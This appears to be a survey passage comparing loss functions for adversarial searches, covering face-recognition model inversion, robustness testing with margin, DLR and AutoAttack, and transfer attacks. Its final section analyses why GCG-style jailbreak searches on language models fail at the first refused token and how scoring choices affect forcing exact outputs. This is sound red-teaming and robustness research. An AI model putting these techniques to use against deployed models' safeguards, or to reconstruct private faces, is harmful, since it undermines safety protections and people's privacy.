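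Better measurements come from model inversion, in which an attacker who has a copy of a face recognition network, but not its private training photographs, tries to reconstruct the faces in them. The attacker picks a person from the network's list of classes and searches for a face that the network assigns to that person. This is the same search as for the dog image, but here it poses a privacy risk.

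Nearly all recent attacks use a generator, typically a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on public photographs of other people. The generator turns a list of numbers into a face, and the attack adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels.

Researchers can't use the attacked network to evaluate the reconstructed image, because the search has already optimized the image to score highly on that network. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) shows three faces that look nothing like the target person or each other, yet the attacked network assigns each of them to that person with a probability close to 1. Researchers therefore train a second classifier, with a different architecture, on the same private photographs, and count an attack as successful if this classifier also assigns the image to the target person. They also use a network's internal features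 to measure how close the reconstruction is to the nearest real photograph of that person.

Older attacks all used the log-probability, in the form of cross-entropy, as their objective. Since 2022, researchers have proposed three replacements, but they disagree about what was wrong with the original objective.

Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, blame suppression. A search can raise the log-probability of "Simon" by making the face look less like Peter and David, which helps to tell Simon apart but doesn't reconstruct him. Their score is the logit with a regularizer:

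$$h \cdot w_t - \lambda \lVert h - h_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations in the network's second-to-last layer, $w_t$ is the list of weights for the target class, and their product is the target's logit. The second term keeps the activations near a reference value estimated from public photographs. Without it, the search could raise the logit just by making all the activations larger.

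With this score, the success rate of an attack called KEDMI rose from 80.5% to 92.5% on one face classifier, and that of an older attack, GMI, rose from 30.6% to 78.5%. The switch from log-probability stopped rewarding suppression, kept the gradient from fading as the network became certain, and added a regularizer. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these three changes.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, blame the fading gradient. They use the margin instead (called "max-margin loss" in this field), which still rewards lowering the strongest rival but doesn't go flat as the target's probability approaches 1. Their attack succeeded 97% to 100% of the time on three classifiers, compared with 63% to 74% for KEDMI. However, they also built a new generator that learns a separate range of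 faces for each target, so these figures don't measure the effect of the margin alone.

Struppek and colleagues also blame the fading gradient, and their replacement is the least familiar of the three. They divide the logits by the sum of their absolute values, which gives a list $u$. The target $v$ is a list with 0.9999 for the right class and 0 for the rest. The loss is the distance between the two in a hyperbolic space, where distances grow rapidly toward the edge:

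$$d(u, v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u - v\rVert^2}{(1 - \lVert u\rVert^2)(1 - \lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

This Poincaré loss behaves differently from all four of the basic scores, as the toy logits for dog, cat and car show.

| Edit | Logits (dog, cat, car) | Poincaré loss for "dog" (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0) | 9.21 |
| Raise "dog" by 1 | (3, 1, 0) | 8.80 |
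| Lower both others by 1 | (2, 0, −1) | 9.21 |
| Add 5 to all three | (7, 6, 5) | 9.74 |
| Multiply all three by 10 | (20, 10, 0) | 9.21 |

Multiplying the logits makes the classifier almost certain but doesn't change the loss, so confidence alone doesn't flatten it. The loss also doesn't improve with the edit that lowers both rivals, because the improvement from bringing "cat" down to zero is canceled by pushing "car" below zero. And the loss gets worse when all the logits rise together, whereas an objective that maximizes the class's logit improves.

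Replacing the Poincaré loss with cross-entropy in an otherwise identical attack cut the success rate from 94.0% to 76.0%. Struppek and colleagues also saw that the cross-entropy gradient soon faded during the search and a badly chosen starting face kept most of its original features, while the Poincaré loss changed the face substantially. Both searches ended with high probabilities for the target. These observations support their diagnosis, but the toy figures show that the Poincaré loss also rewards suppression less than cross-entropy does, so the other diagnosis fits too.

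### How the ranking changes with more models

In *MIBench*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared all four scores by using each in Struppek and colleagues' attack on one classifier of celebrity faces. They then repeated the comparison with model augmentation, which Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues had introduced along with their logit score. In model augmentation, the attacker trains three more networks to imitate the target classifier on public photographs, then searches for a face that scores well on all four networks together.

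| Score | Success rate, target classifier only | Success rate, with three added models | Distance to real photographs, target classifier only | Distance to real photographs, with three added models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 76.9% | 94.6% | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| Margin | 81.2% | 91.8% | 0.871 | 0.815 |
| Logit | 88.6% | 94.5% | 0.806 | 0.764 |
| Poincaré | 91.3% | 90.1% | 0.774 | 0.812 |

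On the target classifier alone, the Poincaré loss has the highest success rate and the log-probability the lowest, 14 points behind. With the added models, the log-probability and the logit are nearly tied for the highest, and the Poincaré loss has the lowest. Qiu and colleagues recommend the logit in this setting, although its success rate is 0.1 points below the log-probability's, well within the error bars. The logit does better on the distances shown here, which come from a separate face recognition network, and its images are slightly more realistic. But when the distances are computed from the second classifier's own features, the Poincaré loss with added models gives the closest faces and the logit the most distant.

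The log-probability rewards suppressing rival classes just as much with four networks as with one, yet its disadvantage disappears with four, so suppression alone is unlikely to explain it. A face can probably suppress rivals in one network through that network's quirks, but a face that scores well on four networks has to contain something they have all learned about the person. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues found signs of overfitting to a single network in an attack that used log-probability. Of 1,500 reconstructions, 26.7% had a low loss on the attacked network but a high loss on another network trained to recognize the same people.

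A second reason is that the target classifier's gradient fades once it is certain, while an imitator that isn't certain yet still gives the search a direction. The published figures don't show which reason matters more.

The log-probability and the logit also do not perform equally well in every setting. In the KEDMI experiments described above, adding models brought the success rate to 84.7% with the log-probability and 92.9% with the logit. Those attacks used small images and an older generator, so the best objective for one attack may not be the best for another.

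Human judgments also differ from the second classifier's results. Qiu and colleagues showed 160 participants real photographs of a person and asked them to pick the three most similar reconstructions. Participants chose faces from the attack by Struppek and colleagues 56% of the time and faces from the attack by Yuan and colleagues 33% of the time, although the second classifier recognized over 90% of both. They chose faces from an attack called Mirror 49% of the time, but the second classifier recognized only 35% of them. A success rate in model inversion is therefore stronger evidence that an image contains what classifiers use to identify someone than that a person would see the resemblance.

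### What the prior contributes

The choice of prior often matters more than the choice of score. In tests by Struppek and colleagues, replacing the Poincaré loss with cross-entropy lowered performance by 18 percentage points. Keeping the Poincaré loss but using a weaker type of generator lowered it by 36 points. Keeping the same type of generator but training it on faces from artworks instead of photographs lowered it by 19 points on one set of celebrities and 46 on another.

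The score and the prior must also be balanced. If a pixel penalty is weighted to suit the logit's gradient, it will overwhelm the log-probability's gradient once the classifier is nearly certain. A fair comparison of two scores therefore needs a separately chosen penalty weight for each.

*Feature Visualization* ranks priors from weak to strong, with no prior at one end, where the search yields adversarial noise, and real photographs at the other. Blurring the image or penalizing differences between neighboring pixels removes noise but also discourages real edges. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step favors patterns that survive these changes. Struppek and colleagues used random crops during the search and again afterwards, to keep only the faces whose probability stayed high across 100 altered copies. Averaged over such copies, the probability for the three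 misleading faces described earlier fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Without this final selection, the attack's success rate dropped from 94.0% to 80.5%, so filtering the results helped almost as much as changing the score.

A trained generator gives the most realistic images but makes it unclear whether a feature comes from the classifier or the generator. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a test of this. They trained a classifier on photographs with the color channels swapped, then searched for class images through a generator trained on normal photographs. The resulting images had the swapped colors, so in this case the classifier's training affected the images despite the generator's strong prior. This is encouraging for color but doesn't guarantee the same for shapes or backgrounds.

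Too strong a prior can also hinder the search. Many GAN-based attacks add a term that rewards images resembling the generator's training photographs. Struppek and colleagues left this term out of their attack because it keeps the search close to those public photographs, while the aim is to approach the private ones. When they added it, the images became very slightly more realistic, but the success rate fell to 79.4%.

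A search can also look for an image whose activations have the same statistics as those of real images of the class, instead of maximizing a score. The search then no longer favors images with a logit far higher than any photograph produces. The regularizer in the logit score of Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues is a partial version of this, since it pulls the activations toward a reference value while the other term raises the logit. Matching statistics requires suitable real images, and the result will reflect whatever those images have in common, including backgrounds that the classifier ignores.

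### What a better score cannot repair

Maximizing any of these scores tends to give one extreme example. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit for which the search produced an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the search generated several images and the objective also rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur. Photographs that activate the unit largely confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a texture and color similar to fur. Using a different score to generate a single image would not have corrected the impression that the unit detects dog heads.

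A deeper problem is that the search and the photographs may exercise different parts of the network. Suppose someone adds a detector $s(x)$ to a classifier that gives 0 for photographs and 1 for the unnatural images that a search passes through. The altered network replaces each logit $z_k(x)$ with

$$z'_k(x) = (1 - s(x))\, z_k(x) + s(x)\, g_k(x)$$

where $g_k$ can be anything, such as a network that responds to pictures of teapots. On every photograph, the altered classifier has the same logits, probabilities and margins as the original. But a search from noise follows $g_k$, and the picture of "dog" will show a teapot. Changing from logits to log-probabilities doesn't help, because both come from the same altered numbers. A strong prior might help by keeping the search among images that the detector treats as photographs, unless the detector can also recognize the generator's output.

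This alteration is deliberate, but ordinary training could produce a milder version of it. A classifier is trained on photographs, and nothing in that training requires it to process noise with the same internal features. A picture made by a search therefore shows directly what raises the score, but it is only indirect evidence of how the network handles real images.

When a generated image suggests that a network links an object to its surroundings, researchers can test the link on real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches and trees but no birds. The search or the prior could have been at fault, so they edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch that the network had captioned correctly. The network's caption still mentioned a bird.

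## Testing whether a classifier's decision can be changed

In a robustness test, the researcher starts from a real photograph that a classifier gets right and looks for a small change that makes the classifier get it wrong. The attack succeeds if the decision changes while the photograph stays within a fixed limit, such as no pixel changing by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. It doesn't matter what the changed photograph looks like or how confident the classifier is in its mistake. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. A weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is, and one cause of a weak attack is a badly chosen score for the search to optimize.

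The margin expresses the aim directly because it is above zero exactly when the attack has succeeded. In a targeted attack, where the researcher wants one particular wrong class, the margin is the one defined earlier. In an untargeted attack, where any mistake will do, it is the highest wrong logit minus the logit of the true class. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) proves that maximizing the margin is equivalent to looking for a mistake. For every wrong class, the attacker finds the allowed change that lifts that class's logit furthest above the true one, then keeps the best result. If the best margin is positive, the changed image is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, no change within the budget produces one. The proof assumes that each search finds the true maximum, which gradient steps on a neural network can't guarantee, so a failed search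 doesn't prove robustness.

### Seven objectives for finding the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change that makes a classifier output a chosen class. Their search minimizes the sum of two terms:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image $x$, and $f$ is a loss meant to be zero or less when the classifier outputs the target. The constant $c$ sets how much reaching the target counts relative to keeping the change small. They tried seven versions of $f$ on 1,000 random cases with a handwritten-digit classifier, and searched for the best $c$ each time.

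| What the search lowers | Success rate | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 100% | 4.35 |
| Highest rival probability minus the target's, cut off at zero | 44% | 3.22 |
| The same, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability, cut off at zero | 55% | 4.03 |
| A shifted logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Highest rival logit minus the target's, cut off at zero | 100% | 3.47 |
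| The same, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 |

These figures are for randomly chosen targets and one of three ways of keeping pixel values valid. The average sizes include only successful attacks, so objectives that failed about half the time look better than they were.

Carlini and Wagner report a threefold difference in quality between the best and worst objectives, and they rank cross-entropy last. Their results show a threefold difference in one setting, where each image was given its easiest target class. Lowering 0.5 minus the target's probability required an average change of 6.52, while lowering the logit margin required 2.18, and both objectives always succeeded. The results support cross-entropy's last place less clearly. Cross-entropy needed changes about 25% larger than the logit margin did, but it never failed, whereas three of the objectives built on probabilities often did.

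Carlini and Wagner explain the differences through the constant $c$. If $c$ is too small, the search never leaves the original image, because any change raises the size penalty more than it lowers the loss. If $c$ is too large, the search moves rapidly toward the target regardless of the size of the change. A single value works for the whole search only if the two terms stay in proportion. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so a loss built on logits keeps a fairly steady gradient. But the target's probability follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at the start and then steepens exponentially. They measured an average gradient of 2^−20 around the original image and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example, so a constant large enough to get the search moving is about half a million times too large by the end.

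This explains why probabilities do badly, but it fits cross-entropy poorly, even though they apply it to both. The earlier formulas show that the gradient of the target's log-probability is close to full strength when the target is unlikely, as it is at the start of a targeted search. The gradients they measured behave like those of a probability instead. The formula printed for the shifted logarithm also can't be right, since it takes the logarithm of a negative number. If they meant −log(2p), that objective is cross-entropy plus a constant, and it came within about 3% of the logit margin. Their experiment is therefore good evidence against optimizing a probability under a size penalty, but much weaker evidence against using cross-entropy in a targeted attack.

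New attacks using the logit margin then broke defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the softened probabilities of a first. Earlier attacks had succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary networks but only 0.5% of the time on distilled ones. The new attacks succeeded every time. The defense had caused gradient masking, in which a classifier seems robust because its gradients don't lead a search to existing adversarial examples.

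### How cross-entropy can prefer the wrong image

In an untargeted attack, the cross-entropy objective has a flaw that no optimizer can fix. Raising the cross-entropy of the true class makes that class less likely, but the classifier makes a mistake only if some other class becomes more likely than the true one. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) introduced an example that shows the difference, which Robey repeats in the thesis. In a slightly adapted version, a classifier has ten classes and the budget allows two altered images.

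| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Other classes | About 0.099 each | One at 0.51, the rest at 0 |
| Cross-entropy of the true class | 2.21 | 0.71 |
| Margin of the highest wrong class | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| Classifier's decision | Right | Wrong |

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy picks image A and reports that the classifier withstood it. An attack that maximizes the margin picks image B.

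The range of cross-entropy values that leave an attack's success uncertain grows with the number of classes. Whatever the number of classes, a cross-entropy below 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) means that the true class has a probability above one half, so the attack has failed. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above 2.30 (the logarithm of 10) means that the true class has a probability below one tenth, so another class must be more probable and the attack has succeeded. Between these two values, the attack may have succeeded or failed. With 1,000 classes, the uncertain range extends to 6.91. With two classes, it disappears, and cross-entropy and the margin rank all images the same way.

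In practice, the choice of objective often has a modest effect on an attack's success rate. In *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran the same 20-step attack with different losses on networks trained on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack succeeded on 48.3% of images with cross-entropy and 49.1% with the margin over the highest rival class. Running a separate search for each wrong class and keeping the best result raised this to 51.4%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the three figures were 41.9%, 45.1% and 47.6%.

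The separate searches help because the highest-scoring rival class at one step may not be the easiest to reach, so a search that always targets it can miss a mistake that starts from a lower-ranked class. Separate searches also give the attack more attempts, so some of the gain would come from the extra computation, whichever score the search optimizes.

### A margin that ignores the scale of the logits

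The margin's own weakness, mentioned earlier, is that it changes with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme scale could in principle mask the margin's gradient. They propose a score called the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. For an image whose true class is $y$, it is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator, with the minus sign, is the untargeted margin. The denominator is the gap between the top logit and the one in third place. Adding a number to every logit changes neither difference, and multiplying every logit changes both by the same factor, which cancels. The toy logits for dog, cat and car show how the score behaves when the true class is "dog" and the attack wants any other answer.

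| Edit | Logits (dog, cat, car) | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0) | −1 | −0.50 |
| Multiply all three by 10 | (20, 10, 0) | −10 | −0.50 |
| Add 5 to all three | (7, 6, 5) | −1 | −0.50 |
| Raise "cat" by 0.5 | (2, 1.5, 0) | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Lower "car" by 1 | (2, 1, −1) | −1 | −0.33 |
| Raise "cat" by 2 | (2, 3, 0) | 1 | 0.33 |

While the classifier is right, DLR lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive only when the decision changes. Croce and Hein designed the denominator to favor images in which one rival class scores as high as the true class and the others score lower. As a side effect, the edit that lowers "car" raises DLR without bringing "cat" any closer to "dog", so DLR isn't a consistent objective in the strict sense. The formula also needs at least three classes.

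For a chosen target class $t$, the numerator becomes $z_y - z_t$. If the denominator stayed the same, a target in third place would give a ratio of exactly 1 whatever the logits' values, and the search would have no gradient. The targeted version therefore replaces the third-highest logit there with the average of the third and fourth.

The scale of a classifier's logits can make it look more robust than it is. In the experiment described earlier, dividing the logits by a constant made a cross-entropy attack far more effective. That classifier gets 81.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right. Before the rescaling, its accuracy under a cross-entropy attack was still 79.7%, but it fell to 44.5% with DLR and to 41.2% with the targeted version of DLR, run for nine wrong classes.

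Across 43 defended classifiers, the effect is smaller. The strongest standard attack left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy, 50.4% with the margin and 50.5% with DLR. Croce and Hein then replaced the fixed step size with one that shrinks when progress stalls, and the averages fell to 54.0%, 49.5% and 48.5%. Dropping cross-entropy lowered accuracy more than improving the optimizer did. DLR's advantage over the margin is mainly that it avoids rare, large failures. On individual classifiers, the margin left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. The choice of loss made little difference on classifiers trained against changes limited in overall size instead of in the largest change to a pixel.

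Gao and colleagues reached a different ranking. They compared seven ways of rescaling the logits inside a targeted attack on CIFAR-10, and the unscaled difference of logits changed the classifier's decision on the most images. The targeted DLR did worse. Both results could hold if DLR's normalization helps on classifiers with badly scaled logits and slightly distorts the search on the rest. Each rescaling also succeeded on some images where the unscaled difference failed, which is a reason to run more than one objective when computing time allows.

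Large logits can make a gradient-based attack fail even on a network with no defense. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found that many images survived an attack on conventionally trained networks only because their cross-entropy was below 10^−8, which left no usable gradient. They tried dividing the logits by a constant, and separately lowering the cross-entropy of the second most likely class instead of raising that of the true class. The second method, which makes the attack targeted and gives it a strong gradient at the start, generally worked better. On one CIFAR-10 network, it cut accuracy from 28.7% to 9.9% under a one-step attack and from 6.3% to 0.1% under a many-step attack. The problem was milder in a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that keeps the logits smaller.

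### AutoAttack and the defenses it broke

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a fixed test that needs no tuning for each defense. One attack raises cross-entropy, and another raises the targeted DLR loss for nine wrong classes. FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that move the image closer to being misclassified, using the classifier's outputs but no gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

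They ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers without random components. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 points. The results for the separate attacks often show what had gone wrong:

- One CIFAR-10 defense had a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%. The cross-entropy attack left 89.5% standing, but the targeted DLR attack left nothing.
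- Another had a reported 66.9%. The cross-entropy attack gave a similar figure, 69.6%, while DLR gave 29.7% and the full test 26.9%.
- An early adversarially trained network had a reported 47.0%. Cross-entropy gave 44.8% and DLR 44.3%, so the choice of score hardly mattered.
- A defense with a reported 52.4% fell to 40.0% under cross-entropy and 32.3% under DLR, but to 20.4% under Square Attack. When a search without gradients beats both gradient attacks by this much, the gradients themselves are misleading, and changing the score can't repair them.

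Cross-entropy is still worth including in the set. In nine tests of defenses with random components, it beat the untargeted DLR every time, by 1 to 5 points. Six of those tests involved classifiers that Grathwohl and colleagues had trained so that the logits also describe how typical an image is. One of these classifiers had a reported robust accuracy of 47.6%, which AutoAttack reduced to 9.9%.

AutoAttack became the standard test. In 2023, Robey and colleagues described it as widely used for leaderboards such as RobustBench, which ranks classifiers by robust accuracy. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. A defense with an unusual design still needs an attack built for it, like those of Tramèr and colleagues.

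Much of its strength may come from the margin. Robey and colleagues wrote a simpler attack that maximizes the plain logit difference for each wrong class, using an ordinary optimizer, 30 steps and a single start. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, its results were within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, which used 100 steps and several restarts. A 30-step attack with the targeted DLR did as well as the simpler attack or very slightly better. These classifiers had topped a leaderboard by withstanding AutoAttack, so they are unlikely to have the masked gradients that make some scores work better than others. The attack by Gao and colleagues, which tries only the few highest-scoring wrong classes, gave results comparable to AutoAttack's in 3% of the time.

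### Targeted examples meant to fool other classifiers

An attacker who can't see inside a classifier can search on their own network, the source model, and hope that the resulting image also fools the hidden classifier. This is called transfer. Transfer is harder when the hidden classifier must output a particular wrong class than when any wrong class will do.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that simple attacks transfer much better than earlier tests had suggested, because those tests stopped after a few steps, before targeted attacks had converged. Replacing cross-entropy with the logit of the target class also improved transfer greatly. The usual explanation, which *S$^4$ST* (2024) derives, is that the cross-entropy gradient shrinks once the source model assigns the target class a high probability, as it did in the single-network searches by Ozbulak and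 colleagues.

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, tracked the logits during such searches. With cross-entropy, the target's logit and its margin over other classes rose quickly in the first few steps. Then the margin stalled, and further steps lowered the logits of the target and competing classes together. When the search maximized the target's logit instead, the margin kept growing, although the competing classes' logits grew too. If cross-entropy stalls because the source model is already certain, dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax should help. With only two classes, a margin of 10 gives the target a probability of 0.99995. Dividing the logits by 5 reduces that probability to 0.88, which leaves more room to increase it.

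The table shows how often the image made a hidden DenseNet-121 output the target class. The search ran on another image classifier, either ResNet-50 or VGG-16.

| Score | From ResNet-50, 20 steps | From ResNet-50, 300 steps | From VGG-16, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.0% | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| Poincaré loss, plus a push away from the original class | 27.9% | 54.8% | 0.5% |
| Logit | 31.4% | 71.8% | 13.9% |
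| Cross-entropy, logits divided by 5 | 33.3% | 77.8% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by 20 | 30.4% | 74.3% | 13.8% |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by the gap between the top two | 33.3% | 76.5% | 14.5% |

After 20 steps the scores are close, but after 300 steps the logit is far ahead of ordinary cross-entropy from both source models, so a short test would have hidden most of its advantage. Dividing the logits by a constant improves cross-entropy enough to match or beat the logit, but the best constant depends on the source model. Dividing by the gap between the top two logits removes the need to choose a constant. It also keeps the target's probability below 0.73 once the target leads, so the gradient can't fade. A later paper by the same group, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), reports that another automatic rescaling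 also outperforms the logit.

A fading gradient is probably not the full explanation. The attacks in this comparison use only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so a small gradient should move the image as far as a large one unless rounding turns it into zero. But dividing the logits also changes the gradient's direction. When the source model is nearly certain, cross-entropy mostly pushes the target away from its few closest rivals. With a large divisor, every class gets nearly the same weight, and Weng and colleagues show that the gradient then points in almost the same direction as the gradient of the plain logit. Using the plain logit is therefore much like using a very large divisor. From ResNet-50, the success rate was 42.7% with no division, peaked at 77.8% with a divisor of 5, and declined to 72.3% with a divisor of 100, about the same as with the plain logit. Transfer seems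 to benefit from some pressure against the closest rivals but suffer when the loss concentrates on them.

The gap between the objectives also depends on how unlikely the target was at the start. When the target was the model's second choice for the original image, cross-entropy fooled the hidden model 77.4% of the time and the logit 83.7%. When the target was the lowest-ranked of 1,000 classes, cross-entropy succeeded 7.0% of the time and the logit 52.4%. Searching on three source models at once didn't fix cross-entropy's poor performance, although adding models had fixed it in the face reconstructions described earlier.

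### One classifier or many

If an image has to fool only the classifier under attack, the search can stop as soon as the margin passes zero. Another classifier's boundary is in a somewhat different place, so an image meant to fool both needs to go well past the first boundary. In the attack that Carlini and Wagner settled on, the loss stops falling when the margin reaches a chosen value. A value of zero gives the smallest change, and a higher value gives an image that the classifier misclassifies with confidence. They used high-confidence images to transfer attacks from an undefended network to a distilled one.

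Weng and colleagues directly compared the two goals. They trained networks to alter photographs so that a classifier would assign them to a target class, using ResNet-50 as the source model. On ResNet-50 itself, the success rates were nearly equal, at 97.2% with ordinary cross-entropy and 99.2% with cross-entropy on logits divided by 5. On four classifiers not used in the training, dividing the logits raised the success rate by 12 to 16 points, a difference that a test on ResNet-50 alone would not have shown.

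The margin is the better score for testing one classifier's robustness, because the target class's logit can rise without becoming the largest. For transfer, the plain logit and cross-entropy with rescaled logits both work better than ordinary cross-entropy, but the differences between those two may not carry over to every system. Weng and colleagues searched on four source models together and tested 100 images on Google's commercial image-recognition service. The service returned the target class for 16 images when the search used the logit, and for 15 when it used cross-entropy with the logits divided by 5.

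## Making a language model produce an exact string

To produce an exact ten-token string under greedy decoding, a language model has to choose the right token ten times in a row, whereas a classifier chooses only one label per image. A search needs a single score for the whole string, so it has to combine the ten positions, and some ways of combining them can give a good score even when one token is wrong, because the other positions make up for it.

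### The log-probability of a string

Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the target's tokens. The string's log-probability is, as before, the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each term is computed with the earlier target tokens already in place, whether or not the model would have produced them. The search therefore doesn't need to generate text. It runs the model once on the prompt followed by the target and reads off the probability of each target token. This is called teacher forcing. *Neural Exec* (2024), a paper on instructions hidden in text that a model reads, uses the resulting log-probability as a graded substitute for testing whether the output exactly matches the target.

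The formula covers any output that starts with the target. If the model should say the string and then stop, the target has to include the token that ends a reply.

Many searches divide the sum by $n$. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) averages the cross-entropy over the target's tokens, though it counts an attack as successful only if greedy decoding yields the whole target. Dividing by $n$ doesn't change which prompt scores best for a fixed target, but it matters when the search compares strings of different lengths. A two-token string with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total log-probability of −1.39 and an average of −0.69. A twenty-token string with 0.8 per token has a total of −4.46 and an average of −0.22. The longer string has the higher average, although the model is about 20 times less likely to produce it. Dividing by $n$ also changes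 how much the string's log-probability counts relative to any other term in the score, such as a penalty on unnatural prompts.

When any of several strings will do, *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) adds up their probabilities and then takes the logarithm. Adding up the log-probabilities instead would reward prompts that make every string moderately likely. Suppose one prompt gives two acceptable strings probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0001, and another gives both 0.05. The first prompt succeeds five times as often, but the second has the higher sum of log-probabilities, −6.0 compared with −9.9.

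### How the decoding method changes the ranking

Take a target of ten tokens and two prompts.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first target token | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| Probability of each of the other nine | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Total log-probability | −4.70 | −5.11 |
| Average log-probability | −0.47 | −0.51 |
| Chance of the string in one random sample | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Greedy decoding | Fails if another first token is likelier | Always produces the string |

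If the researcher will sample from the model, A is the better prompt. The string has a 60% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples after A, and a 45% chance after B. Under greedy decoding, B always produces the string because each target token has a probability above 0.5. A fails if any other first token has a probability above 0.01, which is almost certainly the case.

Most systems modify the distribution they sample from, which can also reverse the ranking. Sampling at a temperature below 1 divides the logits by that temperature before the softmax, which favors likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability. Suppose a single rival token has all the remaining probability at each position. A temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9 then exclude the first target token after A, so the string never appears, while the string's probability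 after B rises to 1.2%.

The score therefore has to match the decoding method. Log-probability is right for plain sampling, and for modified sampling if the search computes it from the modified probabilities. For greedy decoding, it can lead the search away from a prompt that already works. Starting from B, a change that raises the probability of each of the last nine tokens from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 3.65 to the log-probability. If the same change lowers the first token's probability from 0.6 to 0.02, that subtracts 3.40. The total still rises, so the search accepts the change, and greedy decoding stops producing the string.

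### Failures at the first token

*AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) found this kind of failure in jailbreak searches with GCG, a widely used method that swaps prompt tokens to raise the log-probability of a compliant opening and returns the prompt with the lowest loss. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, some low-loss prompts failed and many higher-loss prompts succeeded, although lower-loss prompts were still more likely to succeed. In the low-loss failures, the first target token had a much higher loss than the later ones. The model began with a refusal, so it didn't help that the later tokens were likely after a compliant start.

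When Liao and Sun tried every prompt that the search had generated, the share of 30 requests with at least one success rose from 20% to 77%. This doesn't measure the fault in the loss alone, because it compares one attempt per request with many thousands. Success also meant that two automatic checks found the answer harmful, not that the model had produced the target string. (Zhu and colleagues describe a separate failure in which the model does produce the opening but the rest of the answer is useless.)

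Later tokens are often easy because the earlier ones nearly determine them. After "Once upon a", most models will continue with "time" whatever the prompt was. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a related problem in training, where a model can predict the easy tokens from the part of the answer it is given and so gets too little signal to learn the hard early choice.

Formatting can also make the first token hard to elicit. According to *PAL* (2024), Llama-2-7B strongly tends to begin its replies with a space token, so forcing it to start with a word is much harder than letting it produce the space first. GCG's official code did not account for this.

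### When every token is right but the string is not

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of the gap between score and output. It optimizes a single embedding, the list of numbers that normally represents one input token, so that an unchanged model reproduces a long passage from a book. The search can reach nearly perfect scores because an embedding is much more flexible than text.

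In one experiment with three Llama models, about 99% of the target tokens were the model's top choice under teacher forcing, but greedy decoding reproduced less than 1% of the text. The few errors under teacher forcing were concentrated at the first two positions. Tripling the weight of those two tokens in the loss wasn't enough. With the smallest model, it corrected the first token in all 50 passages, but the second was still wrong in every one.

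Tarasov and colleagues then extended the target one token at a time, adding the next token only once every token so far was the model's top choice. In principle, greedy decoding must reproduce the resulting passage, because it always picks the top choice. The paper's main results list 100% accuracy for this method, but an appendix reports greedy accuracy of 68.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 70.5% for Pythia-1.4B.

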